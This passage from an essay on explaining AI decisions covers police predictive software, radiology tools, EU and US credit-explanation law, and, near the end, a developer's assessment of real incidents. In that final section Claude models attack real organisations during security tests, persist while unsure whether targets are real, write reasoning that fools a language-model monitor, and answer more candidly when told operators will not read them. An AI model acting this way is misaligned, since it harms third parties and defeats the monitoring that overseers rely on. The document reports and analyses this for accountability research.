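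An older experiment, which Clark and Krych cite, isolates the effect better. In 1989 Michael Schober and Herbert Clark compared people who took part in a conversation with others who only overheard it. The overhearers made more mistakes, although they heard the same words. A speaker stops explaining once the partner has understood, which may be before an overhearer has.

The same design would suit a study of refused loans. One applicant would question the lender's program, and another with an identical file would read the transcript. Some files would mistakenly include another person's missed payment. Researchers could count how many people in each group found and disputed the mistake, and ask everyone how confident they were that the decision was right. If those who had questioned the program were more confident but found no more mistakes, the conversation would have reassured them without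 helping them check their files.

The Paderborn group might object that this leaves out the main benefit of a conversation, which is that the applicant's questions change what the program explains. A reader of the transcript would get that benefit second-hand. Adding a third group that receives an ordinary letter would answer the objection. Comparing the letter with the transcript would show the effect of better-chosen content, and comparing the transcript with the conversation would show what taking part adds.

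## Fieldwork and interviews where AI systems are used

An experiment with transcripts would show how taking part in a conversation affects an applicant, but not how explaining works in a lender's office, where staff have deadlines to meet and managers to satisfy. To study this, some researchers have watched people use AI systems at work, and others have interviewed people who use such systems or are subject to their decisions. Fieldwork can show who explains the system's behaviour and what the explanation achieves, but seldom whether the explanation was true of the model, since observers can rarely test that.

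### A police station that replaced its predictions

The fullest account is Waardenburg's doctoral dissertation, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), about a police station in a large Dutch city. She published a shorter version of the study in 2022, with Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva, as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*. For 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019, she followed the station's intelligence department, where about 15 people worked. She observed them for 565 hours, did some of their work herself, and conducted 33 interviews with intelligence officers, police managers, patrol officers and data scientists.

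The station used the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which the Dutch police had built to predict where and when burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes were most likely. Its data scientists divided the country into small squares and described each with 47 variables, such as the average house price and the time since the last burglary. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, to three years of records:

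$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_{47}x_{47})}}$$

Each $x$ is the value of one variable for a square, and each $b$ is a weight learned from past crimes. If the probability $p$ was high enough, the square appeared in colour on a map. A darker colour meant a higher probability, but the map did not show why a square's probability was high.

The managers who decided where to send patrols never really looked at the map. One told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http." The data scientists worked in another building and met the intelligence officers about twice a year. After a trial of CAS in five cities, evaluators from the police academy suggested that intelligence officers interpret the predictions and look for their causes. Until then, these officers had mostly searched databases for their colleagues, a low-status back-office job. The data scientists liked the evaluators' idea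 and assumed that the officers could do this without understanding the model.

At first the officers simply passed the predictions on to the managers. Every week they clicked through 168 combinations of crime type and time slot and typed the results into a long list. They assumed the managers knew what lay behind the predictions, but the managers found the lists too long and vague to use.

To find out how CAS worked, the officers then asked the data scientists for a tool that would show why a square had turned red, and got a list of the variables. One officer, Wendy (Waardenburg changed all the names), said that even the top three variables behind each prediction would be "already something". Another, Fred, said he needed the reason for a prediction to decide what to recommend. If the prediction came from past crimes in the area, he could recommend patrols, but if it came from facts about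 the residents, such as their wealth, it would be better to warn them to improve their locks.

Without such a tool, the officers searched the police records for clues. They wondered why CAS predicted so many burglaries in the morning, and noticed that people who come home to a burgled house can report only a range of times, such as 08:00 to 18:00. They concluded that CAS used only the start of the range. A burglary in this example would then count entirely towards the 08:00 to 12:00 slot, although spreading it evenly over the ten hours would put only 40% of it there. When the officers suggested another method, the data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method".

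The officers had more success learning that the managers wanted short advice they could act on. They cut the predictions they presented from an average of 28 time slots to five, and from 56 locations to two. They dropped burglary predictions if there had been no burglaries the week before, and added details such as outdated locks, a nearby centre for former convicts, or the names of possible suspects. The managers were pleased and gave them about 20 minutes at the start of management meetings.

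Eventually the officers stopped relying on CAS. They had the local IT desk build an Excel tool that sorted past police reports and took account of the whole range of times for each crime. It made no predictions, but they could see how it reached its results. They used it to identify problems and sometimes checked afterwards whether CAS gave the same results. Their advice shrank to a single slide with no sources. The head of the department told them not to tell the managers about these choices. The managers looked at their phones during the presentations and usually followed the advice. Neither they nor the data scientists realised that the officers had stopped relying on CAS.

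This is a problem for anyone who judges an explanation by whether its audience can go on from it. The managers understood, trusted and acted on the advice, so it passed Esposito's test. But they believed they were using CAS, and one said that CAS gave direction to police work. The officers had adapted closely to their audience, as the Paderborn group recommends. Because the managers did not want an account of where the advice came from, adapting to them made it easy to leave the model out.

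The substitution also undid a safeguard against profiling. The police had kept data about individuals out of CAS, but the officers added suspects back when they made the predictions more concrete. An auditor who checked only the model would have found no data about individuals.

Waardenburg attributes the officers' failure to understand CAS to the opacity of machine learning, but CAS used logistic regression, which is one of the easier models to explain. It multiplies each variable's value by a weight and adds up the results. A program could therefore have listed the three variables that did most to raise a square's sum above the average. It could also have added up the contributions of the 28 crime variables and the 19 population variables separately, which would have partly answered Fred. Such a list would not have shown what caused the crimes, and correlated variables might have made it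 unstable. Still, it seems the data scientists gave no explanation at least partly because they didn't think the officers needed one.

It is also unclear whether the officers' advice was better than the predictions it replaced. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year. The station won a national award for this, and managers gave the algorithm much of the credit, but Waardenburg points out that burglars might have moved to cybercrime. She studied one station in depth, though she also attended regional and national meetings of intelligence officers. By the end of her fieldwork, these officers were stressing the need to replace predictions.

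### Radiologists who questioned the tool

People may also use a tool's output when they don't know the reasons for it. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes how this happened in one part of a major American hospital. The field study covered radiologists in three departments, who used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones.

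In all three departments, the tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first impressions and came without an explanation, which made the radiologists less certain. Only those diagnosing lung cancer regularly took the results into account in their final judgement. They put effort into what Lebovitz and colleagues call interrogating the AI, working out how its result related to what they already knew. Radiologists in the other two departments didn't do this.

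Since all the tools were opaque, opacity alone can't account for the difference. But the departments also had different tools and different diagnoses to make, so the comparison doesn't prove that interrogation explains the difference. Taking a tool's result into account also doesn't necessarily lead to a better diagnosis. The radiologists had an advantage over the intelligence officers because they could examine the scan the tool had analysed and judge for themselves, whereas a loan officer who sees only an estimate of 60% has much less to question.

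### Explanations that stay with the engineers

Many explanations never reach the people a model affects. Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), asking how they used feature scores, counterfactuals and similar methods. Most of the organisations that used such methods gave the explanations to their own machine-learning engineers, who used them to find faults in the models. This is useful, but it does little for an applicant unless the engineers fix a fault that would have affected them.

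Interviews from 2020 can't show what organisations do now, but some researchers still see the same gap. In Umeå University's *Umeå researchers take the lead in developing more understandable AI systems* (2026), Kary Främling says that explanations are mainly aimed at professionals, and that people whose loan applications are rejected have no way to understand them. If a system values a house at five million, he would like it to start by explaining the effect of the house's condition, size and location, then give more detail if the owner asks. Främling promotes social XAI, and he offers these views as opinion, without figures.

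### Explaining as teamwork

At the police station, the people who understood the model rarely met those who understood the crimes. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes a workplace where model experts and domain experts solved the problem together. He draws on interviews and group discussions at two predictive maintenance projects in Germany. Predictive maintenance uses data from machines to repair them before they break down.

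One project was at a pump manufacturer whose customer service team monitors pumps at customers' sites. A machine-learning program flags unusual sensor readings, including some that no existing rule would catch. A flag might indicate a fault or something rare but harmless. Data analysts work out which readings triggered it, and service technicians, sometimes with the engineers who develop the pumps, judge what those readings mean. Neither group could explain the flag alone. Herrmann concludes that explaining an AI system is a team's job and that management has to set aside time for it during ordinary work. Staff also need to know when they may pause their work to look for an explanation, and for how long.

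Once the team understands a flag, it protects the customer's pump and adds a new rule to its conventional software. When similar readings arrive again, the software can display the rule behind its warning, much as MYCIN could. Like the intelligence officers, the team replaces an opaque system's output with something it can read, but it does so openly and the original system keeps running. The rule doesn't necessarily describe how the machine-learning program works. It might catch the same readings using different criteria, or miss a slightly different fault that the program would have flagged. The team could check by running both on old sensor data.

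For the other project, at a car maker's chassis plant with about 1,500 staff, Herrmann drew on four in-depth interviews. The early system gave many false warnings, and an operator had to inspect the machine each time. Management considered letting only a few "key users" adjust the system, partly because it feared that other staff would tamper with the warnings to avoid maintenance work. The operators objected that key users would know too little about the individual machines. The dispute was about both how people could understand a warning and who would be allowed to decide what it meant.

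Herrmann also recommends that staff sometimes reach their own decision before seeing the AI's, which helped in the experiments on New York flats. But his chapter is better evidence of what organisations could do than of what works. Several of the arrangements he describes are options that people at the two companies discussed, and some managers hoped to introduce AI with hardly any changes to the organisation. He doesn't measure whether time spent on explanations reduced breakdowns.

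### Showing what colleagues did

Herrmann points out that if an operator overrides a warning, the service team has to be able to understand why. Upol Ehsan and colleagues had already proposed a way to record such decisions in *Expanding Explainability*, published in 2021. Under what they call social transparency, a system shows its recommendation together with what other people did about similar ones: who they were, what they decided, when, and why. A loan officer looking at an estimate of 60% might see this invented record:

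| Who | When | What they did | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer at another branch | March | Approved the loan despite a 60% estimate | The missed payment belonged to someone with the same name |
| Officer at this branch | May | Refused at 60% | The applicant's hours at work had just been cut |
| Senior officer | June | Approved the loan despite a 60% estimate | The income on file was two years old |

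The record would warn the officer that files can contain other people's debts and out-of-date incomes. LIME and SHAP could not reveal either problem, because the model would treat a wrong entry the same way as a correct one. The record explains how people use the model, so it complements an account of the computation but can't replace it.

Ehsan and colleagues explored the idea by interviewing 29 users and developers of AI about an imagined system that recommends sales prices. They concluded that such a record could help people decide how far to trust a recommendation and whom to ask about it. The study didn't observe anyone using such a system, and a real record would depend on what people were willing to write in it. The intelligence officers, for example, had good reason not to write "we didn't use CAS". A newcomer might also copy a senior colleague's decision without asking whether it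 was right. And a lender couldn't simply show the record to applicants, because it contains information about other customers.

### What people would do with an explanation

Asking people what they would do with an explanation may be more informative than asking whether they like it. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) reports interviews with nine doctors and five computer science teachers, which lasted an average of 72 minutes each. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with an AI system's help, and the teachers imagined placing students in courses. Each looked at a mock-up screen and talked through what they would do.

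The interviewees mentioned 12 kinds of information and 60 different actions. Some actions took place on the screen, such as opening a patient's record or asking for more information about the system. Others didn't involve the system, such as calling a pharmacist or speaking to a student's parents. Interviewees also described changes in their thinking. When the researchers asked one doctor what they would do after learning which variables the model had used, the doctor said they would trust the application more, and added, "I know that's not an active verb."

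That answer shows why developers should specify what an explanation is meant to help people do. If it is meant to help doctors catch wrong doses, an explanation that only makes them feel better about the output has failed, and may have made matters worse. The interviewees also did not distinguish the model from the rest of the system, which for them included a "contact us" button. A doctor who doubts a recommendation might find a way to reach someone who knows the system more useful than another chart.

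Mansi and colleagues recorded what people said they would do at an imaginary screen, with no real patient waiting. They interviewed only the users. Patients whose doses were at stake, or students whose courses were, might have wanted different information.

### What decision subjects ask about

In interviews about an employment algorithm and a health wristband, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues talked to people whom such systems could affect. The questions that emerged included whether a wrong classification could harm people and which ethical principles had guided the developers, neither of which is about how the model calculates its output.

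Reuben Binns and colleagues found similar concerns in *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, published in 2018. In three studies, they showed people imagined decisions about matters such as loans and insurance, with different kinds of explanation, and asked whether the decisions seemed just. Participants worried that decisions were arbitrary, that the system judged individuals by generalising from other people, and that it was undignified to treat a person as a number. These objections concern the grounds of a decision, and a more accurate account of the computation might strengthen some of them. The style of explanation made a difference mainly when participants could compare several styles, whereas an applicant normally sees only one.

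These studies can't reliably show how often people want grounds or a remedy instead of a mechanism. Participants were considering proposed systems or imagined decisions, not refusals they had received themselves, and people can't ask about a cut-off they have never heard of.

People may like explanations that don't help them, as in the experiments with AI advice. Applicants could ask for the lender's values and feel better for reading them, when they needed to know that their file contained somebody else's missed payment. Interviews are better for finding out which questions an explanation leaves unanswered than for finding out which answers would help.

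### Three claims for justifications

Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that decision subjects should get both a description of the system and a justification that sets out the norms and values guiding its use. Their position paper presents no new data, and the evidence for its three claims varies in strength.

Kolářová and Schmude claim that justifications meet a need that descriptions of a model can't. They cite classic experiments in which people attributed intentions to moving geometric shapes, and argue that people likewise see an automated decision as expressing the aims of whoever uses the system, and so want to know whether those aims are legitimate. They also cite Markus Langer and colleagues, who list fairness, informed consent and ethics among the things that affected people want from explanations, and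 draw on philosophers' arguments that people are owed reasons. The experiments with shapes show how readily people see purposes, but not what a refused applicant most wants to know. Schmude's earlier interviews are more relevant to that question, though they involved few people.

They next claim that justifications affect whether people accept a decision or contest it. Their best evidence is a project by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues to design an algorithm for distributing donated food. The people affected helped choose how much weight the algorithm should give to considerations such as income, access to food and travel time. They became more willing to accept its decisions, even when a donation did not go where they would have preferred. But a lender that merely tells applicants about priorities they did not help set might not get the same response.

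Greater acceptance isn't always desirable, since a well-written justification could discourage someone from challenging a mistake. Kolářová and Schmude expect justifications to help with challenges too, because people who know an institution's aims can choose a suitable way to object. An applicant who accepts the lender's rule but disputes the missed payment could ask for a correction, while one who thinks the rule is unfair would need to go to a regulator or a court. This is plausible, but Kolářová and Schmude acknowledge that researchers don't yet know which information most helps people contest decisions, or how to measure whether a challenge has succeeded.

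They also claim that having to give justifications makes institutions more accountable, and they support this with a series of arguments. Every automated system contains human choices, because even when a model learns its rules from data, somebody decided what it should predict. An institution can state the norms behind those choices and keep records to show that it follows them. If the records don't match the norms, others can hold it responsible. The Dutch police had a norm of this kind, which was to keep individuals out of CAS. But officers were adding suspects by hand, and a record of the model's inputs would still have shown that the police were following the norm. The records would also need to cover what staff do with the output.

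Kolářová and Schmude give two sample justifications for a system meant to rate the prospects of Austrian job-seekers. One answers a question about harm by setting out arguments on both sides. The other answers a question about ethics by listing the principles that the institution says guided the system, and they suggest adding a separate sheet on whether the system followed those principles. That sheet matters most because, as they concede, a justification without evidence can satisfy its readers even if the system discriminates.

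Kolářová and Schmude don't expect decision subjects to do the checking alone, because people who have to protect themselves without a simple way of doing so tend to give up, as they do with cookie notices on websites. They want institutions to be responsible for establishing that their decisions are legitimate, and individuals to have an easy way to trigger a review. For example, an applicant with reason to doubt a lender's claim that race plays no part in its decisions should be able to require someone to check that claim.

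## Court rulings, laws and incident reports

Some laws already let people demand an account of an automated decision. If the institution gives a vague answer, a court may have to decide what counts as an explanation. The most important European ruling on this question arose from a dispute over a mobile phone contract.

### The refused phone contract

A phone operator refused to sign or renew a contract for 10 euros a month with a woman in Austria, whom the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), although CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

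CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. D&B appealed, claiming the information was a trade secret. The Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in October 2019. D&B had told CK that it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her, but she couldn't work out from this how it had forecast her behaviour.

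After CK won her case, the City of Vienna had to enforce the decision, as Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* recounts. The city refused to act because it thought D&B had already disclosed enough, though the company had added nothing since losing. CK took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna. The court noticed that D&B's information made her look like a particularly good customer, which was hard to reconcile with her having been refused as one. It was considering a much fuller disclosure, including D&B's formula and the value the company had given CK on each factor, and asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR required.

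### What the Court said she must be told

In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union compared the language versions of the GDPR, in which the word for "meaningful" can also suggest that the information is useful, relevant or important. It treated these senses as complementary. The court ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to a person's data to reach a result such as a credit profile, even if the process is complicated. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show the person which of their data the company used and how.

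The Court held that a complex mathematical formula would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The loan example shows the problem on a small scale. The lender could send the refused applicant this formula, where $z_1$ stands for a low income and $z_2$ for a missed payment:

$$f(z_1,z_2)=10+10z_1+20z_2+20z_1z_2$$

It reproduces all four of the model's estimates, so it is faithful to the model. But an applicant who can't read algebra would learn nothing from it, and even one who can would not learn about the 40% limit. The Court suggested that in a case like CK's it might be enough to tell the person the extent to which different data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual explanation does.

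The GDPR entitles people to give their point of view on an automated decision and to contest it. The Court reasoned that they can't do either effectively unless they understand how the company reached the decision. Its ruling therefore draws on both sides of the debate in explainable AI. An explanation must describe what the company "actually applied", which rules out a clear but false story such as the letter blaming unstable employment. It must also be intelligible, because a faithful answer isn't enough if the person can't use it.

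The Court didn't say how closely an explanation has to match a model that nobody can fully describe. A lender with a neural network could compute counterfactuals accurately by rerunning the network, but a summary of the network's "principles" would be an approximation. The Court interprets EU law and doesn't settle the dispute itself, so it left the court in Vienna to decide whether D&B's answer was good enough.

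No one tested what people like CK understand, either. "Intelligible" is a legal standard, and a judge will normally apply it by reading the explanation. Judges are unusually good at reading difficult documents, so they could easily accept a letter that confuses most phone customers. The ruling is good evidence of what European courts will accept as an explanation, and companies will write their letters accordingly. Less than two weeks after the ruling, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to alert its members to the judgment. Experiments would be needed to find out whether the new letters work better than the old ones.

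### Secrets, and who has to answer

D&B had also claimed a trade secret. The Court held that a company which thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access where it would endanger a trade secret, because a country can't fix the result in advance for every case.

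The procedure adds a second person to whom the system must be explained, the judge. The judge may see the whole formula and CK only a summary. They need different things from an explanation because the judge has to check whether the summary is accurate, while CK has to decide how to respond to it. The judge would often need an expert to help check the summary, and CK would have to trust both the judge and the expert.

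CK pursued the credit agency, although it was the phone operator that had refused her. The Court had already held, in a December 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily. Without that ruling, the operator could have said that it didn't know how the score worked, and the agency could have said that it hadn't refused anybody.

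### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's rule covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so a loan officer who seriously considers each case before refusing may take the decision outside it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can still apply if an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

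The applicant would therefore be entitled to an explanation of more than the model. "The main elements of the decision" should include the 40% limit, and "the role of the AI system" should include whether the officer could have overruled the estimate. In Yao's terms, Article 86 gives a right to a role explanation as well as a diagnostic one. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

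It is less clear when people can rely on the Article 86 right to an explanation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and delayed parts of it. According to the new version of *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and the listed exceptions don't include Article 86, so on a plain reading the right already exists.

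Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been delayed. For the uses that Article 86 covers, including credit assessment, those rules apply from 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that until then no credit model is legally high-risk and nobody can invoke the article, because the Act's list of high-risk uses has legal effect only through the delayed rules. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to that list, which is still in the Act. The lender's argument seems stronger, but a court would have to settle the question. In the meantime, the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

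### The American notice

American law requires less explanation but has required it for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must give specific reasons, either in the refusal notice or on request. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards isn't enough.

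Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender has to name the factors it actually scored but needn't explain how or why they counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary also states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A notice that reads "income; payment history" could therefore be faithful to the lender's scoring without telling the applicant that improving either one would have been enough to get the loan.

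However, the commentary is strict about faithfulness. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is "age of automobile". An applicant may find it absurd to be scored on the age of their car. The notice doesn't have to justify the practice, but it does tell the applicant what to challenge.

To find the principal reasons behind a score, the commentary allows a lender to compare the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants. The choice can change the answer, as these invented scores show:

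| Factor | The applicant's points | Average of those just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Payment record | 15 | 25 | 35 |

The applicant falls furthest behind on income when compared with those who only just passed (15 points, against 10 for payment record), but on payment record when compared with everyone (20 points, against 10 for income). With two factors, the notice can list both, but with a model that uses hundreds, the two comparisons could produce quite different lists of four. Shapley values raised the same problem of choosing a comparison, and here the law lets the lender choose.

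The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague reason by saying its model is too complex to understand. In 2023 it added that ticking the nearest box on the bureau's sample form isn't enough if the box doesn't describe the real reason. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is probably too vague. The circulars are guidance, which later leadership can withdraw, but the duty to give specific and accurate reasons would remain because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

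### Whether the law asks for the right thing

European and American law both give a right to a person who has been refused. In *Explanation < Justification* (2019), the legal scholar Talia Gillis and the political theorist Josh Simons argue that the law should instead start by settling who has to justify what to whom, and only then ask what explanation this requires. They think both sides of the debate about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation mistakenly pictured accountability as an isolated individual receiving a technical account of a model. In their view, institutions should have to justify their decision-making systems as a whole, including the human choices in them, to bodies that can scrutinise them over time.

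A set of accurate letters can indeed hide an unjustified system. Suppose the lender built its model from records in which one group of borrowers hardly appeared:

| | Well-represented group | Under-represented group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused with an estimate of 60% | 50 | 150 |
| How many such borrowers really default | 60% | 35% |

All 200 people get a truthful letter saying that the model estimated their risk at 60% because of a low income and a missed payment. But the true risk in the under-represented group is below the lender's limit of 40%, so by its own rule the lender should have approved them. None of the 150 could discover this from the letter or from any counterfactual, but a regulator could by comparing the estimates with what similar borrowers later did.

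A regulator would still miss a single file that wrongly lists someone else's missed payment, because one error would hardly change the lender's statistics. Gillis and Simons are right that justifying the whole process should come first when the process is at fault, but applicants also need the individual right to explanation that Vredenburgh defends.

The CK ruling illustrates what worried Gillis and Simons. After years of litigation, the courts had established what D&B must tell CK about how it used her socio-demographic data, but they had not asked whether such data should affect anyone's chance of getting a phone contract. Article 27 of the AI Act comes closer to what Gillis and Simons want. It will require lenders to assess how a credit model could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it, and to notify a public authority of the results. The article is in the delayed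 part of the Act, and according to the National Law Review, the date for credit assessment has moved from August 2026 to December 2027.

### When a developer explains its own models

An AI system's behaviour sometimes needs explaining even when the system hasn't made a decision about anyone. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. The exercises were supposed to take place in a simulation and, according to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

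In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which tries to explain why the models acted as they did. The explanation was addressed to other researchers, customers, governments and the public. The assessment mixes claims about causes, claims about the models' reasons, and judgements of their conduct, and the evidence for each is different.

#### Causes

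The simplest causal claim is hard to dispute: the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet. But it doesn't explain why a model with a connection used it as it did. To find out why, the researchers took the record of an incident, changed something the model had read, and ran the model again from that point. In the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, they inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps after the reminder. Without a reminder it never stopped. The model's own recent activity therefore apparently made it more likely to carry on.

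Anthropic had less success tracing the behaviour back to the models' training. It found no single root cause, but concluded that extra training on when to respect limits would probably have helped. It compared Mythos 5 with a model that shared the first part of its training but had more exercises of this kind. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, that model averaged 2.8 and Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Anthropic had tried a version of Mythos 5 with some early exercises on respecting limits, but chose one without them, partly because staff found it much more usable. It now calls this a mistake. The admission records what the developers chose and why, which is the kind of design rationale Clancey found missing from MYCIN, and it concerns a choice that people can answer for.

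#### Reasons

In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written this in its chain of thought. In September the company withdrew the explanation, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when the only evidence was the model's own output.

The researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1% of its actions. The researchers then tested whether the stated reasons mattered, again by editing the record. They did the same for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack:

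| Model | What the researchers added | How often it went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the system was real | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record of a long-established real business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
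| Opus 4.7 | A firm instruction from the operator | 0% |

For Opus 4.7, the evidence supports the stated reason fairly well. The model's behaviour changed in response to evidence about permission but not to evidence that the company was real, as one would expect if it was relying on having permission. In the loose sense that Baum and colleagues propose, permission was the model's reason. Graff could still object that this shows only what the behaviour depended on. When the researchers asked who had given permission, the model replied every time that it had none, so it couldn't defend the point of view that the explanation attributed to it.

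The results for Mythos 5 are harder to interpret. With signs that the system was real, it wrote that the system might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the attack just as often. Its belief in a simulation therefore can't fully explain its behaviour. The belief still mattered, because telling the model outright that the system was real did stop the attack, though in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This pattern is consistent with the model treating any uncertainty about whether the system was real as permission to continue.

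Anthropic also used a tool that turns the network's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of 234 places where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output indicated that they were real. The company treats this as weak evidence because the tool's output can be made up. More surprisingly, it still trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Those answers varied with the wording of the question. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 13% of the time normally and 27% when told that the operators wouldn't read its reply. The edited records are better evidence of what affected the model's behaviour, even though they may not quite match a real situation.

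The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring programs, which is itself based on a language model. The program flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about half of them when it couldn't. The reasoning claimed that everything was simulated, which led the program to treat the actions as harmless. Jacovi and Goldberg described this danger of plausible but unfaithful explanations, though here the recipient was another AI system.

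#### Verdicts

Anthropic's main conclusions are that the models showed "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Both conclusions require a standard of good conduct as well as an account of the causes. For bias, the standard is how fresh copies of the model interpret the same evidence. That comparison is a little unfair to Mythos 5, because its instructions had said that it had no internet access. This gave it a legitimate reason, which the copies lacked, to doubt the first signs of the real internet. That reason became weaker as the signs accumulated, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested its assumption.

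In ordinary speech, and often in law, a reckless person knows about a risk and takes it anyway. Anthropic uses the word for a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm, which requires no claim about what the model knew. The edited records support that charge well. The case that Mythos 5 was reckless in the ordinary sense depends on its answers to questions. Soon after settling on its plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in as many as 88% of its answers, but later it mostly denied one. Anthropic also calls the model's assessment of its situation negligent, a charge that doesn't require awareness. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about such questions, including what it means for a model to hold a belief.

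Blaming a model doesn't settle who is accountable for the harm. In the assessment, Anthropic accepts some responsibility, both for audits that failed to warn it and for its choice of training. But the company was judging its own product and decisions, and had already revised its account once. It has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, investigate the incidents with wide access to records and staff.

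In another case outsiders had the evidence first, and a developer is less free to choose a flattering account when someone else has the same records. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of its tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October alongside an independent report, says this happened in nine of 43 runs.

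### An outsider tests a justification

METR had by then examined a different document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argues among other things that misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic addressed this justification to the public and set it out as a chain of numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The company supports the second claim with its experience of earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained these ones and its test results.

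Because the claims are numbered, a critic can accept one and reject another. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did roughly this for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

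An institution can thus reach a defensible conclusion for reasons that don't support it, and a reader who checked only whether METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this. It matters because models are becoming more capable. If the risk is low because of the models' limits, the same conclusion could soon be wrong even if the safeguards don't change.

The review was also limited in scope. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test whether its evidence supported its conclusions but not whether it described the models correctly. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none affected the review's conclusions.

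A later review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR had secured the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

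CK may end up in a similar position if a judge reads D&B's formula and decides not to let her see it. In both cases someone independent checks the account, and the people it concerns have to take part of the result on trust. But the European ruling requires the company to give the secret to the court, which decides what to disclose, whereas Anthropic chose to give METR access and kept the final say over what the public could read.
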